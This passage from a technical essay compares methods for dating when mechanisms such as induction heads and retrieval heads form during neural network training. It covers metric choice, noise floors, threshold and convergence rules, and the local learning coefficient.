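The same results show that the law overestimates the effect of increasing context length or batch size when these are already large. At batch size 16, going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 brought emergence forward from about 3,210 updates to 2,870, a reduction of 11%, while the law implies 35%. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 brought it forward by 16%, while the law implies 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that larger batches eventually stop improving the quality of each update. They also saw signs that very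 long contexts might delay emergence, perhaps because the head has more tokens to search through, but they treat this as unconfirmed. Zhao cautions that a scaling law may summarise observed behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. This law summarises the configurations in the middle of the range well, but it is risky to apply it to larger ones.

### Four dates for one model

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate law for each metric, so we can calculate how much the date depends on the choice of metric. The dates below are calculated from the fitted coefficients, not measured. The right-hand column uses Pythia's batch and context sizes.

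| Metric | Updates at batch 16, context 1,024 | Updates at batch 1,024, context 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | 2,900 | 409 |
| Logit attribution | 3,170 | 425 |
| Recall, mean rank | 3,410 | 324 |
| Recall, accuracy | 9,200 | 451 |

In the small-batch configuration, recall accuracy gives a date more than three times as late as prefix matching does, a difference of about 100 million tokens. The other three dates are fairly close together, so most of the delay arises because accuracy requires the correct token to rank first. With Pythia's settings, the gap between prefix matching and accuracy shrinks to about 10%, so a researcher who compared metrics only on Pythia might have concluded that the choice hardly matters.

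The fits are not precise enough to order the dates in the right-hand column. They put the improvement in mean rank before the rise in prefix matching, but the team reports that recall always improves after the head scores. Fitting error is the more likely explanation for this conflict, and it could equally explain the 42-update difference between 409 and 451. Pythia's developers also saved no checkpoint between updates 256 and 512, and all four dates fall within that interval.

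### Setting the noise floor

Dating a mechanism's onset requires a noise floor, a score that a head without the mechanism is unlikely to exceed. The average score of such heads is too low, because a head can exceed it by luck, especially when it has few tokens to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues simulated heads that divide their attention at random, with every possible division equally likely, and found the score that only 1% of them would exceed. It was 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.29, 0.16 and 0.08 in the same tests, so the floor is at least roughly twice the average.

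Those levels apply to one head, but researchers usually track the best head in the model. If heads vary independently, the chance that at least one passes a 1% level is about 15% in the team's smallest model, which has 16 heads, and 76% in their 125-million-parameter model, which has 144. Simulating the maximum score across all heads corrects for this, with the threshold set at a level that the maximum rarely exceeds. Onset also requires the score to stay above the floor, which further reduces false detections.

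Simulated random attention also doesn't account for heads that score well by doing some other job. With a context of 4, the test sequence is two tokens repeated, such as K P K P. The token to copy after the second K is the P just before it, so a previous-token head would get a perfect score without matching any tokens. In the 50-token test, a head that always attends 49 positions back would also get a perfect score. Varying the length of the sequence would expose such a head.

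Trained heads that cannot contain the mechanism can provide a more realistic baseline. An ordinary one-layer transformer never forms induction heads, but its heads learn other attention patterns from the text. Training one on the same data and recording its best prefix-matching score at each checkpoint would show how high a score those patterns alone can produce.

### Metrics that create or hide a jump

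The best-known argument that a metric can create a jump concerns models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Many of the benchmarks gave credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model has probability *p* of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is correct is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the apparent jumps became gradual improvement.

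Recall accuracy carries some of the same risk, because the correct token doesn't count until it ranks first. This cut-off can't fully explain the jump in induction heads, since Aoyama and colleagues also saw abrupt changes in mean rank and prefix matching, which have no such cut-off. But the prefix-matching score has a milder distortion, because the softmax that produces attention weights exponentiates a head's raw scores. If a head is choosing among 75 positions and its raw score for the correct one leads the rest by 0, 2, 4 and then 6, its attention to that position is 1%, 9%, 42% and then 85%. Steady growth in the model's learned weights can therefore look like slow progress followed by a surge.

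A metric can also fail to show a change. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of four labeled items followed by a query item that the model must label. Three tasks assign different labels to the same items, so the model must infer from the labeled examples which task applies.

With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in steps, with plateaus at 30–40% and about 75% before it reached 100%. The team tracked three attention metrics alongside it:

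- how much the query attends to itself;
- how much it attends to the labels in the examples;
- how much each label attends to its own item.

The model ignored the examples on the lowest accuracy plateau. It used their labels on the next plateau but not the items the labels belonged to, and by the end it used the item-label pairs. The team marked a shift in accuracy wherever it rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps, and the attention metrics shifted at the same points.

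With two heads per layer, the plateaus disappeared and accuracy rose smoothly. One head came to ignore the examples, while the other learned to use the pairs. While learning to do so, the second head shifted markedly to the label-based pattern at around step 30,000. A rule based on jumps in accuracy would have missed this change. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar changes may occur in large language models while their loss falls smoothly. Their evidence is thin, because the one large model they examined, GPT2-XL, was already fully trained. They could look for the finished circuit's attention patterns but could not watch them form.

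Accuracy can also miss a circuit that contributes very little. The team worked out how much the label-based circuit should help in a simplified version with two tasks. A model that ignores the examples has two candidate labels for the query and must guess. If one of them appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the remaining candidate is correct. With *K* classes of items, the chance of this simplifies to 4/(*K* − 1), which gives an expected accuracy of

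$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

That is 79% with 8 classes but only 52% with 128. In the three-task experiments, models with 128 or more classes seemed to skip the middle plateau. The formula could explain this, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the circuit never formed or formed but made too little difference to notice.

### Choosing the time axis

The choice between updates and tokens for the horizontal axis also matters. Within one run at a constant batch size, the two are proportional, so the choice only changes the unit. Between runs, it can change which model appears to form a mechanism first. At a context length of 1,024 tokens, the fit for prefix matching puts the emergence of induction heads at about 2,900 updates (48 million tokens) with a batch size of 16, and at about 810 updates (424 million tokens) with a batch size of 512. The large-batch model therefore forms them more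 than three times sooner when measured in updates, but almost nine times later when measured in tokens.

Tokens are the natural unit for tracing a mechanism to its training data, and updates are the natural unit for studying the optimiser. To compare runs, Aoyama and colleagues propose "token-weighted updates", defined as *U* × *B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62. Emergence occurs at about 574,000 token-weighted updates wherever the law holds. However, these exponents apply to prefix matching, and those for recall accuracy are 0.59 and 0.80. An axis that aligns when heads emerge in different models will therefore not align when recall accuracy emerges.

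Even updates are not fully comparable between these runs. Every model trained for a billion tokens, with a learning-rate schedule that spanned the whole run. The batch-16 model reached its predicted emergence point about 5% of the way through, near the peak learning rate, while the batch-512 model reached its predicted point at 42%, when the rate had dropped considerably. Some of the apparent effect of batch size may therefore come from the schedule.

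A logarithmic axis suits comparisons of ratios and checkpoints whose spacing widens during training. Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and every 100 million after that. The gap between checkpoints is therefore about a fifth of the date at 48 million tokens and about a quarter at 424 million, so the two uncertainties look similar on a logarithmic plot.

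Plotting the curve against the logarithm of steps also shifts any date that depends on its slope. In the first setting of the magnet example, *u* rises most steeply at step 461 when plotted against steps, but at about step 471 when plotted against their logarithm. The shift is small because the rise is short compared with the time before it. It would be larger for a mechanism that forms slowly.

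## Threshold rules

Suppose a run has checkpoints at positions *t*₁ to *tₙ*, in steps or tokens, with scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*. The table defines four threshold rules and two change-point rules. Researchers use both kinds to date formation, but a change-point rule relies on the shape of the score curve and needs no set level.

| Rule | Date of formation | What it needs from the run |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | First checkpoint with a score above the noise floor, if later scores stay above it | Later checkpoints, as confirmation |
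| Fixed level | First checkpoint with a score at or above a chosen level | Nothing after the crossing |
| Half range | First checkpoint with a score at or above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores | The whole run |
| Persistent crossing | First of *k* consecutive checkpoints at or above a level | *k* − 1 checkpoints after the crossing |
| Steepest slope | The interval in which (*sᵢ*₊₁ − *sᵢ*)/(*tᵢ*₊₁ − *tᵢ*) is largest | The whole run |
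| First knot | The first bend in a line of three straight segments fitted to the scores | The whole run, including a plateau |

### First crossings

The onset rule assumes that the noise floor is known and stays constant during training. Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose the score of a model without the mechanism has a 1% chance of exceeding the floor at any one checkpoint. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, the chance of at least one false crossing is 87% over 200 checkpoints, the number Olsson and colleagues saved for each small model. The definition therefore requires the score to stay above the floor.

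Dating an onset also requires closely spaced checkpoints, because a mechanism can go from undetectable to strong between two of them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. These checkpoints showed that the scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before a measure of influence between matching tokens did. But the new run used a different data order and different hardware, so its dates don't apply to the published model.

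A second training pass can give the same resolution without changing the run. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) trained networks that grok and recorded their accuracy, loss and a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's state) every 100 steps, but saved no weights. It then selected the steps to save, retrained each network from the same random seed, saved it only at those steps and compared the hashes with those from the first pass.

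A fixed level is the only rule in the table that gives a final answer at the moment of crossing. Using it across models assumes that the level means the same thing in each one. One of Xu's milestones is five heads that each attend to the induction target at least 50 times as much as to other positions. Pythia 1B and OLMoE reach it, but Xu finds that OLMo 1B never does, because its final circuit has only three such heads. Using this milestone as the criterion would therefore miss OLMo 1B's circuit.

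The rule should also record when the score *first* crosses the level, not whether it is above the level now. Some of the grokking networks fell back below 95% test accuracy long after they had learned to generalise. Classing every checkpoint below 95% as "before the transition" would have put some very late ones in that group. The drawback of using the first crossing is that a head whose score spikes and then decays still gets a date, as if it had lasted.

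### Half the observed range

The half-range rule sets the threshold at the midpoint of each run's own score range. This helps when models reach different plateaus. For example, Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches leave models with weaker induction heads at the end of training. If one model's score rises from 0 to 0.8 and another's from 0 to 0.3, a fixed threshold of 0.4 gives a formation time only for the first model, whereas the half-range rule uses 0.4 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

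A threshold set between a run's lowest and highest scores assumes that those scores represent "absent" and "present". A single outlier can therefore move the threshold. If the score is still climbing, a longer run also raises the maximum and may delay the estimated formation date. The rule gives a date for any curve that isn't perfectly flat, including pure noise, so one needs a separate test that something formed at all.

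### Crossings that last

Requiring several scores in a row above the threshold removes most false alarms. In the 200-checkpoint example, the chance of a false date falls from 87% to about 2% with two in a row and to about 0.02% with three. The real improvement is smaller, because a head that scores well by accident at one checkpoint will often do so at the next, when its weights have barely changed.

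The time a mechanism must persist before it counts as formed should be measured in tokens or steps rather than checkpoints. On the checkpoint schedule that Aoyama and colleagues used, three checkpoints in a row can span 20 million tokens early in the run and 200 million later, so with a fixed *k*, a mechanism that forms late must persist for ten times as many tokens. Any persistence requirement also misses mechanisms that form and disappear within the required period.

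The strictest version requires the score to stay above the level until the end of the run. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes how such a rule failed, even though the team had chosen it before the analysis. To find when the set of neurons that carries a given concept settles, they measured how much of the set two checkpoints shared. The rule gave twelve concepts the same date, 1.527 trillion tokens. The checkpoint itself was sound, but the rule was faulty because a final score above the level always passes, since no later score can fall below it.

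The corrected rule requires an observed crossing, with at least one checkpoint below the level before it and at least two checkpoints after it. These conditions are worth adding to any threshold rule. For example, if the score is already above the level at the first checkpoint, the run shows only that the crossing happened earlier.

### The steepest slope and the first knot

Aoyama and colleagues cite *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) as an example of the steepest-slope rule. That study followed the language model BERT as some of its attention heads abruptly began to attend to each word's syntactic neighbours. It calls this moment the "structure onset" and finds that scores on a grammar test suddenly improve afterwards.

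"Onset" is a misleading name for a date based on the steepest slope, because an S-shaped curve is steepest well after it begins to rise. In the first setting of the magnet example, the slope is steepest at step 461, when *u* is at half its final value, so the steepest-slope and half-range rules give the same date. They can give different dates on a curve that is lopsided or rises twice.

The steepest-slope rule is also very sensitive to noise, and more frequent checkpoints can make the problem worse. At its steepest, *u* rises by 0.005 per step. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.02, the difference between two of them has an error of about 0.028. With checkpoints 50 steps apart, *u* rises by 0.24 over the steepest interval, well above this error. With a checkpoint at every step, the true rise between checkpoints is at most 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from noise.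 Smoothing the curve solves this, but the date then depends on the amount of smoothing. If the spacing of checkpoints varies, the rule also has to divide each rise by the length of its interval, or it will tend to pick the longest intervals.

The first-knot rule, which Aoyama and colleagues used, takes all the scores into account. Its three segments are meant to match an initial flat stretch, an abrupt improvement and a plateau. The fitted line has the form

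$$\hat{s}(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2\,(t-k_1)_+ + a_3\,(t-k_2)_+,$$

where (*x*)₊ equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The fit chooses the four coefficients and the two knots, *k*₁ < *k*₂, to make the squared errors as small as possible, and *k*₁ is the date. In the magnet example, with closely spaced checkpoints and the outer segments held flat at 0 and 1, the first knot falls at about step 330, when *u* has reached 7% of its final value. The knot is therefore close to an onset, but finding it requires no noise floor.

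The fit makes a strong assumption about the curve's shape. A score that rises, falls and then levels off needs four segments, and a three-segment fit may put its first knot at the peak. If the run ends before the plateau, the fit places the spare segment elsewhere, which can move the first knot. The fit also returns a knot for a curve that never rises, so the team needed the simulated noise floor to exclude models with very short contexts.

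The spacing of checkpoints also affects the fit, because an ordinary fit weights every score equally. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per model, 20 of them from the first tenth of training, so the fit locates an early rise much more precisely than a late one.

### A midpoint date for retrieval heads

Bayram (2026) used a midpoint rule on the open model OLMo-2 7B in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A retrieval head copies needed information from far back in a text. To find such heads, Bayram hid a random passphrase in a long passage and asked the model for it. A head counted as one if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase in more than 10% of tests.

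Bayram repeated this at 45 checkpoints, saved 20,000 steps (about 84 billion tokens) apart. The count stayed near 100 for about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to a plateau of 300 to 449. Under the midpoint rule, the onset was at step 480,000.

At step 700,000 the count dropped to 112 before returning to the plateau. Bayram points out that a rule based on the largest jump would have picked this recovery, putting the date about a trillion tokens too late. Requiring the count to stay above the midpoint until the end of the run would have had the same effect. The first crossing of the midpoint came before the dip, so the dip could not affect it.

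All the checkpoints come from a single training run, so the study doesn't show how far the formation date would move in a second run. Bayram warns that the abruptness may depend on that run's optimiser, data and learning-rate schedule.

The claim that retrieval heads formed at step 480,000 is also doubtful. By the same detection method, the finished OLMo-2 has only 81 to 95 of them, fewer than the checkpoints had before the supposed onset, and Bayram does not reconcile the two figures. Yet when Bayram disabled 87 of these heads, the model's accuracy at finding the passphrase fell from 100% to 0%, while disabling 87 randomly chosen other heads had no effect. The hundred or so heads at the earliest checkpoint may therefore already have been enough for the task. Step 480,000 marks a tripling in the number of heads above the 10% level. If many heads had been just below that level, a modest increase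 could have produced the tripling.

### An exact result with a level of one half

In a simple enough model, one can prove how a threshold date behaves. Musat and colleagues, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, did this for a two-layer transformer that sees *N* pairs, each an item followed by its label, and must then give the label of one of the items. Three numbers describe the induction head in this model:

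- α is how strongly each label attends to the item before it;
- β is how strongly the final item attends to the label whose item matches;
- γ is how strongly the model outputs what the second layer has retrieved.

The team trained the model with every other parameter held at zero and found that the induction head formed in much the same way, but slightly faster. For the proof, they assumed that all three numbers start at zero. They defined each number as emerging when it first reaches 1/2, and the induction head as having emerged when all three exceed 1/2.

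γ provably always emerges first, after a time proportional to *N*. β emerges next and then α, both after times proportional to *N*². With many pairs, doubling *N* therefore makes the head take about four times as long to emerge.

Attention starts out evenly spread, so the second layer at first retrieves an average of everything in the context. The correct label contributes only a fraction of order 1/*N* to that average, which makes the training signal for γ equally weak. The signal for β is weaker still, of order 1/*N*², because it depends on the product of two quantities that are each about 1/*N*. These are the second layer's attention to the correct label and the fraction of the matching item that the first layer has copied to that label's position. As β grows, the signal for α strengthens, and α grows soon after.

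Musat and colleagues give no reason for choosing 1/2 in their main text, but the *N*² result does not depend on it. Any other fixed level for α would change only the multiplier. We can estimate by how much with an approximation that is not in the paper. When *N* is very large and γ has settled near 1, the team's assumptions lead to

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \frac{\beta\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}.$$

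Dividing the second equation by the first gives α ≈ β²/2, so the time for α to reach a level *L* is

$$t_L \approx 2N^2\int_0^{\sqrt{2L}} e^{-x^2/2}\,dx.$$

The integral is the area under part of a bell curve, and it hardly grows once *L* is large. Levels of 1/2, 1, 2 and 4 give times of about 1.7*N*², 2.1*N*², 2.4*N*² and 2.5*N*². Doubling the level from 2 to 4 increases the time by only about 4%, because α is rising almost vertically by then, so the exact level matters little when growth is sharp.

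However, α reaches 1/2 before that steep part, so a threshold of 1/2 counts the head as having emerged when it still barely works. At α = 1/2, the correct item gets only *e*^{1/2} ≈ 1.65 times as much attention as any other token. With 32 pairs, that is about 2.5% of the last label's attention, compared with 1.6% if attention were even.

The *N*² result also seems to conflict with the finding that longer contexts make induction heads emerge after fewer updates in language models. The difference probably comes from the task. Here, each sequence gives the model one prediction to learn from, and extra pairs only make the right answer harder to find. In ordinary text, a longer context also brings more predictions per update and more repetition.

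### Deriving the decision from a theorem

In *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) tried to replace visual judgement with a mathematical criterion. They studied the 3 × 3 grids of weights, called filters, in image-recognition networks. Each filter, once centred and rescaled, is a point in nine-dimensional space, and earlier work had found that these points tend to form circles in trained networks.

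To find the circles, the team linked all points closer together than some distance and gradually increased the distance. Loops appear among the linked points and later fill in. If loop *i* lasts over a range ℓᵢ of distances, its share of the total is *pᵢ* = ℓᵢ/Σℓⱼ, and the persistent entropy is

$$\mathrm{PE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

This is near zero when one loop dominates and high when many loops have similar shares.

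The theorem gives a minimum difference in entropy between two separate stretches of training. In the "dispersed" stretch, at least *m* loops each have a share of *c* or more. In the "condensed" stretch, there are at most *S* loops, and the largest *k* of them, with *k* less than *m*, have a combined share of more than 1 − *c*. For the first layer of networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the team used *c* = 0.028, *m* = 32 and *k* = *S* = 2. With these values, the entropy must be at least 3.37 in the dispersed stretch and at most log 2 = 0.69 in the condensed one, so the difference is at least 2.68.

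The theorem therefore assumes that the two regimes exist and does not locate the boundary between them. The dates come from a separate procedure, which needs the whole training run. It tries many values of *c*, *m* and *k* and keeps those that best combine a large gap with a large share of classified checkpoints. The team also chose by hand how short-lived a loop must be to count as noise, and they capped *k* after inspecting the loops, so the method replaces an arbitrary level with other arbitrary choices.

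The team reports that the measured entropy difference exceeded the theoretical minimum in every case. The proof guarantees this for any checkpoints that meet the two conditions, and the procedure labels checkpoints by those same conditions, so the result is not independent confirmation.

The procedure usefully leaves checkpoints unclassified if they meet neither condition, so it dates the change to an interval. For the first layer on MNIST, the change falls between iterations 100 and 500. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, it runs from iteration 500 to about 11,100 out of 20,000. The team describes both transitions as clean, but the CIFAR-10 change takes up about half the run, so it is hard to call sharp. The dates also describe groups of networks, since the team pooled the filters of 100 networks for MNIST and 60 for CIFAR-10.

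Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A mechanism could form without changing how the total is distributed across the loops, and the entropy would not detect it.

### Arbitrary levels and interval dates

The main objection to threshold rules is that any level is arbitrary. Nothing special happens in the network when a score passes 0.4 rather than 0.35, and a researcher who wants one mechanism to come before another may be able to find a level that gives that order. Fixing the level before seeing the data prevents this, but the level can still be a poor choice.

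It is better to report the formation date for a range of thresholds. If the score rises smoothly, raising the threshold by a small amount δ delays the date by roughly δ divided by the slope. For a score that climbs by 0.01 per million tokens, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 delays the date by 10 million tokens. If the score climbs a hundred times more slowly, the same change delays the date by a billion tokens.

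The choice of threshold can change the conclusion, as Xu's results for Pythia 1B show. Induction heads appear at about 6 billion tokens. A tenth of all heads have become attention sinks by the same checkpoint, but half have done so only at 300 billion, so sinks form either alongside induction heads or after 50 times as many tokens, depending on the threshold. It is more informative to say that sinks begin to spread at around the time induction heads appear and continue to spread long afterwards. Xu also notes that any gap between the two onsets is too short for the available checkpoints to show, so even the apparent coincidence at 6 billion tokens is uncertain.

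A formation date is therefore better treated as an interval. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) defines a formation window for each induction head, from when its score rises above a noise floor of about 0.1 to when it reaches a stable 0.4 to 0.5. Gaps between checkpoints widen the interval, because a crossing first seen at *tᵢ* happened somewhere after *tᵢ*₋₁. A cautious interval starts at the last checkpoint before the score crosses the lowest plausible threshold and ends at the first checkpoint after it crosses the highest.

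Agreement between levels can also be misleading. Bayram's checkpoints are 84 billion tokens apart, more than 30 times the width of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A mechanism that forms that quickly would get the same date at every level because its rise fits between two checkpoints. Interpolating linearly between the two scores gives a more precise date, but the checkpoints don't show whether the score rose in a straight line.

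Intervals make it easier to check which of two mechanisms formed first. If one mechanism's interval ends before the other's begins, the order holds for every level in the range. If the intervals overlap, those checkpoints may not be enough to determine the order. Some intervals have only one known end. For example, induction heads in OLMoE formed within the first 20 billion tokens, and OLMo 1B had not reached Xu's five-head milestone when training stopped.

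## Convergence rules

A convergence rule dates a mechanism's formation to when its score stops changing. The rule must define "stops", because a measured score always moves a little and many curves plateau before rising further.

### Flat, close to its best, and staying there

A workable definition of convergence requires that the score be nearly flat over some stretch of training ahead, that it be close to the best value it will reach later, and that both conditions hold for a while. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with every tolerance specified. It uses the rule to determine when validation accuracy levels off in language models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Accuracy is a measure of behaviour, but the same rule works for any score with one value per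 checkpoint, including prefix matching.

The team measured accuracy every five steps, smoothed it by fitting a fifth-degree polynomial, and read off the fitted curve at 400 points, *y*₁ to *y*₄₀₀. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. The convergence date is the earliest point *g* at which

$$|y_{g+40}-y_g| \le \max(0.005,\; 0.02\,\Delta)$$

$$\max_{j\ge g}\,(y_j-y_g) \le \max(0.005,\; 0.10\,\Delta)$$

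and from which both conditions hold for at least 24 points in a row.

The magnet example shows what each condition adds. Here the conditions are applied to the exact curve, not the polynomial, for the first setting in a run of 1,000 steps. Flatness alone, even if it has to last, would date convergence to step 0, because *u* grows very slowly at first. Closeness alone would date it to step 570, when *u* is at 90% of its final value but still gains another 0.085 over the next 100 steps. Both conditions together date it to step 648, when *u* is at 98% of its final value.

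The tolerances scale with Δ, so the rule applies equally to strong and weak mechanisms. But because they have a fixed minimum of 0.005, a score that never varies by more than that counts as converged from the start, and the rule assigns a date even to a head that never forms. Like the half-range rule, it needs a separate test of whether a mechanism formed.

Jia and colleagues applied the rule to three runs of the open model Qwen3-8B. The runs differed in how strongly a difference in reward between two answers changed the odds of the model giving one over the other. Accuracy levelled off earlier when this effect was stronger. They call a plateau premature if a different algorithm could have improved the same model further, so a model that has reached a real plateau may still be able to learn more.

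### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers look for plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is not specific to any mechanism. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and describes the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the weights. The landscape is degenerate at a given setting of the weights if they can move in certain directions without changing the loss, and a lower LLC means a more degenerate landscape.

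Let *w*\* be a local minimum of the loss, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. Suppose the model has a single weight and the loss is *w*². The settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a length of 2ε^{1/2}, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^{1/4} and λ is 1/4. A weight that does nothing contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms, the contributions add up, so the LLC resembles a count of the parameters in use. It does not measure steepness, since *w*² and 100*w*² both give 1/2.

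Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC with a random walk that starts from a checkpoint's weights. The walk drifts towards lower loss, and a tether keeps it near its starting point. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right),$$

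where ℓ_n is the loss on *n* examples, the expectation is the average loss along the walk, and β sets how strongly the loss steers it. In a degenerate landscape the walk easily finds low-loss settings, so the estimate is low. For a language model of only 3 million parameters, covering all the checkpoints took about 200 GPU-hours.

The local learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. Tethering the sampling strongly enough to the checkpoint's weights has given stable estimates throughout training, but why the method works there is an open problem. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn that they cannot guarantee accurate values for transformers, though they have reason to trust how the values rank different heads. If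 the values rank checkpoints equally reliably, that is enough to locate a peak or trough in the coefficient over training.

The reason to look at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. Given *n* examples, the most probable region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of *n*ℓ + λ log *n*, where ℓ is the region's loss and λ measures its complexity. With few examples, a simple region with a low λ is most probable. With more examples, a region with lower loss and higher λ can suddenly become more probable. If its loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 5 higher, the switch happens at about 4,200 examples. This switch resembles the jump between two minima in the theory of copying heads. Training by small weight updates is a different process from Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian theory only as an analogy. They expect a larger model to change more gradually,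 with brief pauses between changes.

One rule places a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) has zero slope against the logarithm of training time. Where the curve slows down without quite levelling off, the flattest point counts as a boundary if its slope is below a tolerance. The boundaries therefore depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance.

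### Stages in two small transformers

The team applied this rule to two models. One was a language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, a design that Olsson and colleagues had also studied. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to perform linear regression. Each sequence pairs inputs with noisy outputs of a hidden linear function, and the model predicts the output for each new input. The function changes between sequences, so the model must infer it from the examples in each one.

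| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model learns which token tends to follow which. By the end, its score for predicting from token pairs is within 0.3 nats of the best possible. |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Its predictions improve on common sequences of three and four tokens. Removing its information about position begins to raise the loss. |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the previous token. The LLC falls. |
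| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improves. |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | The team found no significant change. |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model's predictions shrink towards zero, the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the examples. |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the model's internal values, go to zero. The LLC falls. |
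| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Both trends continue, and the loss of weights spreads to earlier normalisation layers. The LLC falls further. |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | The team found no significant change. |

The boundaries are fairly reproducible. The team trained each model with five random seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into further stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. The rule also detects changes that simpler measures miss. Statistics based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the regression model's four boundaries.

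The match between the stages and what the models learned is weaker evidence. The team identified the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them. Most of the stages are long, so a search over many metrics was likely to find something in each. Some changes also straddle a boundary. The regression model's predictions reach their smallest size slightly after LR1 ends, and attention to the previous token starts to rise in LM2. Hoogland and colleagues say only that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in the models, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work.

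### Why a plateau need not mark a finished mechanism

The boundary between LM3 and LM4, at step 8,500, falls in the middle of the induction circuit's formation. Attention to the previous token is still rising in the first-layer heads, and the main rise in prefix matching in the second-layer heads is still to come. The circuit is therefore only half formed at this plateau, and the stage in which the other half forms lasts another 8,500 steps. The stage rule requires only that the LLC curve be locally flat, not that the LLC be close to its final value or stay flat. This is reasonable for dividing training into stages, but it cannot show that a mechanism has finished forming.

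The LLC also describes the whole model, so an increase due to one component can offset a decrease due to another. Wang and colleagues measured it for one head at a time by letting only that head's weights vary during the random walk. In language models of the same design, the heads' curves started out alike, then separated according to what each head did. The two induction heads ended with nearly the same value, but in-context learning had developed at different times in each, so a single plateau for the whole model cannot date both. When the team measured the loss on computer code instead of general text, one of the two had a clearly higher value. Consistent with this, removing that head did more damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

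A mechanism can also form without producing a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC noticeably. The LLC is more useful for finding periods of training to examine closely, since it can detect a change before anyone knows which mechanism to test for.

### When flat does not mean finished

A convergence date requires data from well after that date. With the 400-point rule, the window and the persistence requirement together take up about 16% of the run, so a 1,000-step run cannot give a date after about step 840. For a mechanism that settles later, the rule gives only a lower bound. Continuing the run can also change a date already assigned, because the second condition compares the score with every later value, and the added steps may include a higher one.

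A plateau before a late transition looks the same as convergence. Yang's grokking networks generalised only long after they had memorised their training examples. If Yang had stopped training halfway to that point, accuracy on unseen examples could have been mistaken for a converged score. Training for longer helps, but nobody knows in advance how much longer is enough, since reducing weight decay alone delayed the same transition more than tenfold. Jia and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had levelled off. This is a sensible way to save compute, but their runs could not have shown a second rise.

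A falling learning rate can also flatten a curve. In the magnet example, suppose *u* moves at a speed proportional to a learning rate that falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps. The run is then equivalent to 500 steps at the full rate, and *u* ends at 0.69 instead of 1. It rises by only about 0.005 in the last 50 steps, although another 50 steps at the full rate would add 0.17. Plotting the score against the cumulative learning rate instead of steps reveals the problem in this example, because the curve is still climbing steeply at the end. A more direct check is to continue training from the last checkpoint at a higher rate and see whether the score moves. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their learning rate constant.

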